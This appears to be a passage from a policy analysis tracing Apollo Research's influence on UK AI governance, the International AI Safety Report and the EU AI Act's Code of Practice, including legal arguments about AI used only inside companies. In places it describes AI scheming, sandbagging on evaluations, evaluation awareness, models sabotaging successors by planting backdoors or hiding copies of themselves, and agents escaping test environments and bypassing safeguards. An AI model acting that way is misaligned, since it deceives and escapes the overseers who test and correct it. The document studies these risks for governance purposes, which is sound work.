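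The conference shows that officials and companies heard the proposal. There is no sign that Britain adopted it, and such information sharing is still voluntary. Apollo reused the idea in a later paper, where precursory capabilities would act as finer tripwires in companies' own safety policies. That version would need the companies' agreement but no government action.

In one case AISI clearly influenced Apollo. Evaluators need software that gives a model a series of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. At the time of its first-year review, Apollo was still extending its own in-house system. AISI released its system, Inspect, free of charge that spring, and Apollo later adopted it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, and suggests that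 it could become the industry standard.

Shared software probably makes it easier for AISI to run tests that Apollo has written, and for Apollo to build on AISI's. It also means that AISI, a government body, now shapes the everyday tools of an outside group that advises it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo among the British organisations that have developed around AISI and the Bletchley summit, which seems a fair description. This close relationship makes influence harder to trace, because two groups that use the same tools on the same problems may reach the same conclusions without either persuading the other.

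### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the science of AI risk for governments and makes no policy recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition and has contributions from over 100 experts. Apollo says that Charlotte Stix led that edition's chapter on loss of control.

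The report's list of contributors doesn't quite support this. It names three chapter leads, Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, and places Stix in a separate writing group of 24 people. The two accounts may be compatible, because loss of control is an eight-page section within the chapter on risks rather than a main chapter, and the list doesn't record who drafted which section. Stix may well have led the drafting of those pages, but the list confirms only a contribution to the report. It also includes Hobbhahn as one of many informal reviewers.

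AISI hosts the report's secretariat, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice *International Resource* (2025) records a £720,000 contract for Mila, the Canadian research institute, to hire and pay the people who would write and produce the report. But under the notice, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, chooses the writers, so Stix's place on the report doesn't show that Apollo influenced the British government. Apollo most likely became involved through Bengio, who cited its trading experiment in 2023 and has since written an article for TIME with Apollo on AI that companies use internally.

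The report classes loss of control, along with ordinary unreliability, as a risk from malfunctions. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also warned that evaluation awareness and loopholes in tests could let dangerous capabilities go undetected, which is close to Apollo's argument. By 2026 several companies and government testers had found the same thing, so the warning need not have come from Apollo.

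The report's first edition, published in January 2025, defined loss-of-control scenarios as those in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in the safety-engineering paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Ten months after that edition, Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concluded that neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries offered a common definition clear enough to act on.

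The *Playbook* grades loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts. The mildest grade is "deviation", followed by "bounded" and then "strict" loss of control. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files against instructions and staff stop it within an hour. This wouldn't meet the international report's definition, because people regained control, but it could count as a deviation on Apollo's scale. The *Playbook* also recommends measures that governments and companies can take without first determining whether a model is scheming. They can restrict where they use an AI system, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

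Apollo's scale would be more useful than the international definition to an official deciding which incidents companies must report. The international definition suits discussions of catastrophe better, but a rule based on it would miss nearly every incident so far. The British government hasn't visibly adopted the scale, and the Cabinet Office's 2026 description of loss of control has no grades of severity. Together, the two documents suggest that Apollo has helped keep governments' attention on the subject but hasn't yet persuaded Britain to use its definition.

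### Parliament's inquiries

Apollo seems to have made little formal use of Parliament to make its case. Its overview of its governance work mentions meetings with British parliamentarians and members of the House of Lords, but doesn't mention giving evidence to a committee.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses of Parliament, recommended a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its main reasons were discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. Witnesses on seven of the committee's panels between October 2025 and February 2026 included Amnesty International UK, Privacy International, Meta and Microsoft, but nobody from Apollo. Apollo may have sent one of the more than 70 written submissions the committee received, but it has not said so publicly.

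Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that researchers had seen AI systems engage in "deception, scheming, power-seeking". Apollo tests for these behaviours, and Serban may have had its studies in mind, among others. Such indirect influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

A second committee's report is much closer to Apollo's agenda. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no powers to require access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. The committee also wanted controls on AI that companies use internally before release, a subject Apollo had covered in a long report.

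Apollo would score very highly on preference attainment alone in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). But the committee gave a simpler reason for its concern, which was that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The report's witness list for the 13 October hearing includes no one from Apollo. It does include Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and one of Apollo's three official advisers in 2024, but the connection is weak because he was there to speak for his own organisation. The committee may have received written evidence from Apollo, but the incidents would explain its conclusions just as well without it.

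### AISI's lack of legal powers

AISI still can't compel a company to hand over a model. Ministers are less willing to legislate than they were a few years ago. In early 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the Sunak government's "firm recognition that new legislation will be needed" for highly capable AI. The Labour government that followed at first kept this position. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister saying in March 2025 that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate. By July the same minister, answering a question about statutory powers for AISI, wrote only that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

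Andy Burnham's government has put international principles first. In September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Later that month Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The deadline for replying to the human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, then passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

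Burnham wants an agreement called the Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, and that the government also plans legislation on cybersecurity. Apollo has asked for versions of the incident reporting and safety checks, but so have many others. American opposition is an obvious difficulty for the plan. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the same meeting. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the British government itself struggling to agree how far rules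 should go and which risks they should address.

AISI's voluntary model has produced results. Beaumont reported that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. He thought developers kept cooperating because the tests were rigorous and reproducible. He is not a neutral judge, but companies did keep giving AISI their models when they were free to stop. AISI can also change its tests as quickly as the technology changes, which might be difficult for a regulator working from a detailed statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who generally admire AISI, note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

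The business committee pointed out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the direct reach of British law. Parliament could make AISI's access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain, but a company might then release the model there late, or not at all, and AISI would lose the early access that makes its work valuable. If AISI could fine companies, they might also tell it less about problems they had found themselves.

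The argument against the voluntary model is that it protects least when a company, or its home government, doesn't want to cooperate. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who concluded that the institute could no longer take that access for granted.

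Seventeen days is a long time when developers release new models every few months. A British access law probably wouldn't have prevented the interruption, though, because the companies would still have faced pressure from the government that regulates them at home. The case for new powers looks stronger where a company is already selling a model in Britain. A legal duty to report serious incidents would cover companies that prefer to keep them quiet. A power to restrict a model would matter if AISI and the developer disagreed about whether it was safe, because AISI can currently only advise.

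The AI Security Institute's dependence on companies' goodwill may also affect how much the public learns. Until its first trends report in December 2025, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. Some of that secrecy was surely necessary, since publishing a weakness can help an attacker. But because the institute needs companies' permission to test new models, it also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them over earlier ones. Apollo's 2023 proposal for a regulator would have weakened that incentive, though Apollo has much the same one itself because it also needs developers to give it access.

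## Textual evidence from the EU Code of Practice

The final Code of Practice covers most of the subjects Apollo works on. It lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and it requires companies to guard against models that underperform on purpose in tests and, usually, to bring in outside evaluators. Apollo took part in the drafting, but so did about a thousand others, and no public document connects any of the wording to Apollo. In the last round of drafting, between March and July 2025, the drafters added detail about deceptive models but removed several provisions that resembled Apollo's more specific requests.

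### How the Code was written

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt only with models that pose systemic risk, and covered how companies assess that risk, reduce it by technical means, and organise themselves to manage it. Nine of the 13 experts led these three groups and wrote the Safety and Security chapter, the part of the Code that concerns Apollo.

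A consultation before the drafting drew 427 submissions. The first draft was published on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, reports that participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July.

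*Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that took part, puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. *From Code to Compliance*, by Prović (2025), who works at the AI Office, puts it at over 1,000. Companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

Comparing the drafts is not straightforward. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that they might have left a passage unchanged only because they had not got round to it. In the third draft they added notes explaining many of their changes, but credited "stakeholders" without naming any. The final text has no such notes, so the last round of changes is the hardest to trace.

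### Apollo's part in the drafting

In its December 2024 update, Apollo Research listed the Code among "a select number of leading governance processes" it had joined as an expert contributor. The process wasn't very selective, since it had a thousand participants, but there is no reason to doubt that Apollo took part. The AI Act's implementation was a main focus for its governance team in the second half of 2024, a period that includes the first two drafts.

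Apollo planned to focus in 2025 on AI that companies use internally and to move staff time towards Britain and the United States. If it kept to this plan, it had less time for Brussels when the drafters were settling the final wording. It may still have commented on every draft, and it later reported further meetings with AI Office staff.

Apollo has published no submission to the Code. The same update lists written submissions to the American standards agency NIST, to Singapore and to the United Nations, but none to the Code's drafters. This is only weak evidence that Apollo made none, because participants commented through a survey that was not open to the public. Apollo's public contribution was a 2024 opinion article in Euractiv, a news outlet covering EU politics, on using evaluations to meet the AI Act's compliance deadline. Apollo described the article as part of an effort to improve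 public understanding of evaluations. Drafters may have read it, but it doesn't show what Apollo asked for in the working groups.

Apollo also joined standards work in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. That work could matter more in the long run, since the chairs expected the Code to serve as a bridge until formal European standards were ready. Apollo hasn't published what it proposed to the committee either.

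Apollo's clearest personal connection among the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who had cited its insider-trading experiment in 2023. Bengio led the group on technical measures. Matthias Samwald's group on risk assessment handled the definition of loss of control, and Marietje Schaake's governance group handled the rules on outside evaluators. The groups worked closely together, so Bengio could have raised Apollo's concerns with either of the other groups, but nothing public indicates that he did.

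### Loss of control and deception

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text in full. Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft already listed loss of control, according to *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes that draft's wording on outside testing. The passages on loss of control and outside testing both changed several times.

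| Draft | Loss of control | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Loss of control over powerful autonomous models | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office |
| Second, December 2024 | New label: "Loss of human oversight" | Companies could skip it for a model similar enough to an existing one |
| Third, March 2025 | Old label again; "the inability to oversee and control autonomous" models | Independent assessors for every systemic risk, with exceptions |
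| Final, July 2025 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with exceptions |

The chairs said they restored the label "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. Apollo may have been among them. But the British government had used similar language since 2023, and the AI Act's preamble mentions problems of control, so many other participants had reason to ask for it.

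The change in the definition matters more. The March version covered only autonomous models, and only where the inability to control them might lead to large-scale threats or to other systemic risks. The July version has neither limit. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot has a dangerous habit that no amount of retraining removes. The chatbot isn't acting autonomously, so the March wording might not have applied, but the company has lost the ability to "modify" the model. (The Act's general definition of systemic risk still requires a significant impact on the EU market.)

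Apollo's own scale of severity appeared in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, four months after the Code, so it can't have influenced this wording. Apollo evidently didn't think the Code had settled the definition.

The Code describes much of the behaviour that Apollo calls "scheming", though it never uses that word. Its definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Its list of model tendencies that can create systemic risk includes misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems. A separate list of risky abilities includes evading human oversight and detecting when a test is under way.

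Companies must also use the best available techniques to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose. The rule applies to tests for all four named risks, so a company checking whether its model could help with a biological attack must consider whether the model is sandbagging. This requirement closely resembles Apollo's argument in June 2024 that deception undermines every other safety test.

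Most of the sentence was already in the March draft, without the example of sandbagging. In July the drafters made a larger addition to their account of what makes a test reliable. The new examples of good practice include obtaining readable and representative traces of a model's reasoning, and using techniques to measure or reduce its ability to evade oversight. These late, technical additions are among the most likely places to find Apollo's influence. Apollo's study of in-context scheming, published in December 2024, included a model that deliberately failed arithmetic questions. But the drafters could have taken the point from that paper without any lobbying by Apollo, or from AI companies and government institutes studying the same problem.

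On other points the final text is looser. In March the chairs wanted the test results that companies report to the AI Office to meet the standard of a leading machine-learning conference or scientific journal. The July text instead requires "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning that results are accurate within the test, a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

The drafters also changed how companies set the levels of risk they will accept. The March draft let a company define a level by what a model can do, what it tends to do, or the harm it might cause. The final text requires levels based on what a model can do and makes those based on tendencies optional. Scheming is a tendency, so a company could set a limit on how much AI research its model can do unaided without saying how much deception it would tolerate.

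Evaluation awareness makes the requirement about behaviour outside the test especially hard to meet. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. A company can use the best available techniques, as the Code specifies, and still not know whether the model behaves similarly with customers.

### When companies must use outside evaluators

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must test it for each systemic risk and have independent outside evaluators do the same. An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. It must not depend on the signatory financially or be under its control. This last condition is delicate for an organisation like Apollo, which earns part of its income from contracts with AI developers.

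The company must give the evaluator enough access, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Access can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. In March the chairs had told companies to provide "the lowest level of access sufficient" for rigorous testing. The final text omits this phrase and instead tells companies to manage the security risks of deeper access.

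A company can go without an outside evaluator in two situations. One is when the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", such as an earlier model that has been through the whole process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must see no new way for it to cause harm. A model that underperformed on purpose might therefore escape outside testing. The Code partly addresses this by applying its evaluation rules to the benchmarks too, but the company checks its own work at that stage.

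The other situation is when the company looks for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can still release the model, but it must first allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the failure to the AI Office.

These exceptions partly reflect objections to the earlier drafts. The chairs recorded the objections in the third draft without saying who raised them, but the worries about trade secrets and paperwork probably came mainly from companies.

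- **Too few evaluators.** Some stakeholders thought the field too immature to support a duty of this kind. The chairs proposed a grace period until November 2025. The final text has no grace period but keeps the exception for a failed search.
- **Trade secrets.** The chairs replied that a company could turn down an evaluator who would not protect confidential information, even if no other qualified evaluator was available.
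- **Testing by the AI Office.** The second draft had named the AI Office as a possible evaluator. The chairs answered that companies could choose their own.
- **Access after release.** Some objected to giving researchers "non-restrictive access" to models already on the market. The chairs said that ordinary access through a company's programming interface was enough, and allowed stricter conditions for versions without safeguards.
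- **Vagueness and paperwork.** The chairs added criteria for expertise, access and time, and let companies combine the results of outside tests done after release in a single report.

Apollo agreed with the objectors that evaluators were scarce. In June 2024 it had described the field as being in its "early stages of development". Apollo concluded that this was a good time for governments to build up the field, whereas the objectors saw a reason for delay. A legal duty should attract people and money to the work, but less so if companies can release a model after searching for an evaluator and not finding one.

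The severity of the shortage depends on how many models the rules cover. The chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter. If ten companies each released two substantially new models a year, and each model needed a 20-day test for each of the four named risks, testing would take 1,600 days of work a year, or about seven full-time teams, which seems manageable. But Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold, and the chairs warned of hundreds within a few years. Two hundred new models a year would require more than 70 teams, unless most of the models qualified for an exception.

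The shortage may well be worst in Apollo's field. Many security firms can test for hacking skills, but few organisations have experience testing for loss of control. Because the duty applies to each risk separately, a company could have outside tests for cyber-attacks and none for deception.

Others thought the drafters had asked too little. Partnership on AI welcomed outside evaluation but wanted more detailed guidance and stronger legal protection for evaluators. The final text forbids companies to retaliate against outside researchers who test a released model and follow certain rules. It also forbids companies to delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would be dangerous. The March draft had allowed 30 calendar days.

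### Apollo's 2024 positions beside the final text

Apollo's five policy positions predate the drafting, so the Code can't have influenced them. The table sets them beside the final text.

| Apollo's position, June 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 | Other plausible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations alone cannot assure safety | Adopted: companies must also have safeguards, cybersecurity and monitoring after release | Article 55 of the Act; companies' own safety policies |
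| Test throughout a model's life | Mostly adopted: light tests during development, a full assessment before release | The Act's preamble; company practice |
| Connect test results to incident data | Partly: an incident can trigger a new assessment, but there is no system for dropping tests that fail | Article 55, which already required incident reports |
| Support outside evaluators | Partly: a duty to use them, with exceptions, but no certification or code of conduct | The Act's preamble; international commitments; Partnership on AI |
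| States monitor AI capabilities together | Very little: companies send forecasts and reports to the AI Office | The chairs, who wanted the AI Office to do more abroad |

The Code would score well on preference attainment, since it at least partly meets four of the five positions, but much of the agreement comes from the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives Article 55 as the legal basis for its commitments on identifying and analysing risk. In the third draft, the chairs based the duty to use outside assessors on Article 55 and recital 114, which already mentions independent external testing as an option. The chairs turned that option into a general rule, which is the largest step the Code takes towards Apollo's positions.

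Companies were another source. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with public documents from over a dozen AI companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A relevant passage may fall well short of what the Code requires, but the drafters clearly didn't need Apollo to tell them about safety frameworks or model testing. Prović also points to international agreements, including the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and argues that outside scrutiny was already part of this consensus.

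Specific ideas and unusual words are better evidence than general agreement, because fewer people are likely to have suggested them. The March draft contained several provisions that resembled Apollo's more specific requests. None of them survived intact:

- Companies could choose assessors "recognised by the AI Office". Apollo had asked for eventual certification of evaluators.
- The AI Office could list testing methods as insufficient. Apollo had wanted governments to drop tests that don't work.
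- Companies would try to measure a model's progress towards a dangerous level with "systemic risk indicators". These resemble the "precursory capabilities" in Apollo's paper for the AISI conference.
- Companies promised not to retaliate against workers who reported risks to the AI Office. Apollo had asked for whistleblower channels. In the final text, non-retaliation is only an example of a healthy company culture.

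The removals don't necessarily mean that anyone rejected Apollo's advice. The chairs wrote of "challenging legal constraints", and a voluntary code for companies is poorly suited to creating a certification scheme. In their closing statement, the chairs also urged the AI Office to set up a reporting channel for whistleblowers. But Apollo's most distinctive ideas were still left out, as they were in Britain.

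One example in the March draft is especially close to Apollo's research. To illustrate an unacceptable level of loss of control, the chairs described a model that sabotages future models by corrupting their training data and planting backdoors, or hidden flaws, in their code. Three months earlier, Apollo had announced plans to test whether models could sabotage AI research, for instance by training a backdoor into another AI system. The timing is consistent with Apollo having influenced the example, but AI companies were also studying sabotage, and the chairs wrote that their examples implied no endorsement. The final text omits the example, though its security rules still require companies to guard against sabotage by models.

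The two documents also share the word "affordances". Apollo asked for assessments that take account of a model's "available affordances", roughly the tools and opportunities its surroundings give it. The Code calls for companies to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances matter because a model with internet access and a bank account can do more harm than the same model without them. But the term is old in psychology and design, and other AI researchers use it too, so the shared word is weak evidence that Apollo influenced the Code.

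### Apollo's claim to have informed legislation

In its overview of its governance work, Apollo Research claims more broadly that its research on evaluations "has informed and continues to inform legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic", but it doesn't name a law, a provision or an official. The research covers access for evaluators, their legal protection and the limits of testing, all of which appear in the Code.

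It is hard to identify a European law that the claim could refer to. Apollo most likely had no part in the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, and Britain has passed no comparable law. The Code is the obvious candidate, but it is a voluntary document that helps companies comply with legislation. The term "legislative frameworks" may be broad enough to include it.

"Informed" is also a weak claim, which would be true if an official had read one of Apollo's papers before drafting a clause, even if the clause would have come out the same. Apollo's meetings with the AI Office and its place in the drafting make that claim credible, but they don't support the stronger claim that a rule would be different without Apollo. Partnership on AI was somewhat more specific about its own role. It wrote that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations, and it named the sections it had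 commented on. Both organisations could be right, since hundreds of participants sent comments and many of them probably wanted similar things.

A few documents would largely settle the question for the Code. Apollo's comments on the second draft would show whether it asked for the label "loss of control" to be restored. Its comments on the third draft, due by 30 March 2025, would show whether it proposed the example of sandbagging or the new wording on evading oversight. Other participants' comments on the same passages would show how many made the same request. Working versions from between March and July, or the chairs' notes on them, could show when each phrase was added and why.

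The stronger reading would look doubtful if Apollo sent no comments on the third draft, or if a working version already contained the new wording before Apollo's comments arrived. It would look much more plausible if Apollo proposed a recognisable phrase that nobody else had suggested. The Commission may hold many of these comments and working versions. EU law lets residents request them, although the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or its own decision-making. Apollo could also publish its own comments.

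## Legal argument about AI used only inside companies

Apollo's clearest attempt to influence how officials interpret a law concerns AI that a company uses internally and may never release. Matteo Pistillo, an Apollo researcher, argues that the EU's AI Act already covers much of this use. His case is fairly strong for AI systems, such as a coding assistant with its tools and interface, but weaker for the general-purpose models inside them, which are subject to the duties Apollo cares most about. There is no public sign that the Commission, a court or a regulator has adopted the argument.

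### Why Apollo worries about internal use

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also seem to have been used inside their companies before their public release.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues), a report Apollo published in April 2025, predicted that companies would increasingly keep their strongest models to themselves. A model that can do AI research may earn its developer more by speeding up the developer's own work than by serving customers. Competitors can also learn from a model once it is on sale. The examples above support the claim that companies use their best models internally first, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will stop releasing them, since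 all four models reached the public.

Stix and colleagues also expected internal models to have fewer restrictions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which refuses no request, and a company might let a model work on its own code or train its successors. But they acknowledged there was no public evidence of what access companies gave, so this part of the report relies on reasoning about incentives.

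The report focuses on two dangers. The first is loss of control when a company uses AI to automate AI research and each model helps build the next. A scheming model could sabotage safety research, hide copies of itself or plant flaws in its successors, while the company trusted it with more because its work was useful.

Even without scheming, progress could become too fast for people to oversee. Stix and colleagues illustrated this with a rough calculation, assuming that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and that automated researchers raise this to nine times. Since 9^0.5 = 3, a normal year's progress would then take six months. They described this as tripling the rate of progress, but by the usual measure it is a doubling. Tripling the rate would make algorithms 27 times as efficient each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. The calculation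 illustrates compounding but isn't a forecast, because the size of the boost is assumed.

The second danger is that a few executives or researchers with private access to a very capable system could use it to gain power, and in the extreme case to stage a coup. Outsiders might see no warning if the company had improved its models mainly through better software, because it would not have needed to build conspicuous new data centres.

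Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies. Before staff start using a model, the company would test it for scheming and check that its controls would hold if the model tried to evade them. A written policy would set out which staff and other AI systems could use the model, and for what. One team would run the tests, and a separate board of outside experts or government officials would decide whether to approve the model's use. The company would share its results with selected government agencies and plan with them for emergencies. Stix and colleagues conceded that a company might overrule or disband such a board.

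Its legal chapter reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and found that many define "deployment" broadly enough to include a company's own use. A footnote adds that the report isn't recommending that officials read them this way. The chapter also misquoted the AI Act as applying when a provider puts a general-purpose model "into service", a phrase the Act uses only for AI systems. Pistillo later corrected the mistake, and the difference between models and systems became the main difficulty for his own argument.

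### Four ways the Act could cover an internal system

Pistillo set out his reading in a memorandum in December 2025, revised it in January 2026 and submitted a version that May as a chapter for a legal commentary on the Act. He calls the question open but clearly favours one answer. In the memorandum, he goes through Article 2, which defines what the Act covers.

Suppose a US company has trained a general-purpose model above the Act's computing threshold and hasn't released it. Its engineers use the model through an internal coding assistant. Most of them are in California, but 40 work in Dublin.

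The first route relies on the phrase "putting into service". Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Giving the assistant to the Dublin engineers seems to fit this definition. This is Pistillo's strongest step, because it is hard to see what "own use" means if it excludes a company's use of its own system. Some doubt remains over "supply", which the Act doesn't define. Pistillo takes it to mean making available, as in other EU product rules. He also notes that nobody yet knows how courts will read "in the Union", which could matter if the assistant runs on servers in California.

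Another route is "placing on the market", also in Article 2(1)(a). The Act defines this as first making a system available on the EU market, including for use "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo argues that a company's own business is such an activity, citing the Commission's guide to product rules and an EU regulation on deforestation. That regulation expressly includes goods for use in a trader's own business, but the AI Act's definition does not, so the comparison gives the argument limited support. The drafters would also have had little reason to mention "own use" separately under putting into service if a company's own use already counted as placing a system on the market.

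Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers (those who use an AI system in their work) that are established or located in the EU. Pistillo suggests this could include a foreign developer's European staff. It would be safer to say the company's Irish office is the deployer, since employees normally act for their employer. Either way, deployers have lighter obligations under the Act than providers.

Article 2(1)(c) applies when a system's output is used in the EU, even if the system and its provider are elsewhere. On a literal reading, it would apply even if the Dublin engineers couldn't use the assistant themselves, as long as their colleagues in California sent them code it had written. This reading is hard to limit, because it might also cover any American company whose AI-written code ends up in software that Europeans use.

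Together, these provisions are good grounds for concluding that the coding assistant falls within the Act, but this alone would change little for the company. The Act's main duties on AI systems depend on how people use them, and helping engineers write code is probably not a high-risk use, though it might be if the assistant also rated the engineers' performance. The duties on systemic risk, in Article 55, apply only to models rather than AI systems.

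### Whether the model is covered too

Article 2(1)(a) mentions providers placing general-purpose models on the market, but not putting them into service. The European Commission's introduction to the Act, *Scope and objectives*, makes the same distinction. The company could therefore accept that the Act covers its coding assistant and still argue that it has no duties for the model inside it.

Pistillo's main answer comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble. Under that recital, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. In the example, the assistant contains the model and the company has put the assistant into service, so Article 55 would apply. Pistillo adds that a model can do little without the tools and connections that make it part of a system, so the recital would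 exclude few models in serious internal use.

He also argues that the opposite reading would have odd results, because the Act would cover a specialised system built on something like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, but not a more capable general-purpose model in the same laboratory. He concedes in a footnote that this might be consistent with the Act, which some lawyers think imposes lighter duties on models than on systems.

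The rest of Recital 97 makes the answer less certain. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The company would surely rely on this exemption. Apollo could reply that an assistant that writes the code for the company's products is essential to them. It could also point to the recital's next sentence, under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That sentence seems to me the best support for Apollo's conclusion, though the company could answer that no duties are "relevant" until the model is on the market.

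Another difficulty is that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. A company whose engineers use a model to build its successor can call that development. Unlike the Act's separate exception for science, this exclusion doesn't require the research to be scientific or to be the model's only purpose. It ends once the model is placed on the market, so the dispute again depends on whether the model already counts as placed on the market under Recital 97.

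Recitals help courts to interpret a law but can't override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle when he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, which appears to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research. The company's lawyers could use the same principle against Recital 97, because Article 3(9) already defines "placing on the market". Pistillo could answer that Recital 97 explains the definition, whereas Recital 109 would contradict an article. This distinction is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

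### The exceptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research, if such research is also the "sole purpose" for which it puts them to use. AI companies do a lot of research, so a broad reading could exempt much of the internal use that worries Apollo.

Pistillo reads the exception narrowly. "Specifically" and "sole" suggest that the company must have built the model for science and must use it for nothing else. Recital 25 also treats "product-oriented" research separately and applies the Act once a resulting system goes into service. The Act would therefore still cover a model that helps engineers improve a commercial chatbot.

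Pistillo separates the two kinds of research by analogy with REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, work counts as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up its manufacture counts as product-oriented research. Pistillo would therefore exempt small experiments in which researchers deliberately train a flawed model to study the flaw, and much of the work on how models function internally, but not work on better training methods or more efficient use of chips.

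The analogy with REACH is the weakest part of Pistillo's answer. AI research has no obvious equivalent of REACH's one-tonne limit, and he points out that the Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous. The EU's data protection law treats scientific research more broadly than REACH does, and its preamble includes technological development and privately funded research. A test based on purpose would be no easier to apply than one based on scale, because a discovery about how models work may end up in the next product.

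In the example, though, the company probably doesn't qualify even without the comparison to REACH, because it trained a general-purpose model and its engineers use the model for ordinary commercial work. A harder case would be a general-purpose model inside a system that the company had built only for scientific research. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether both must qualify.

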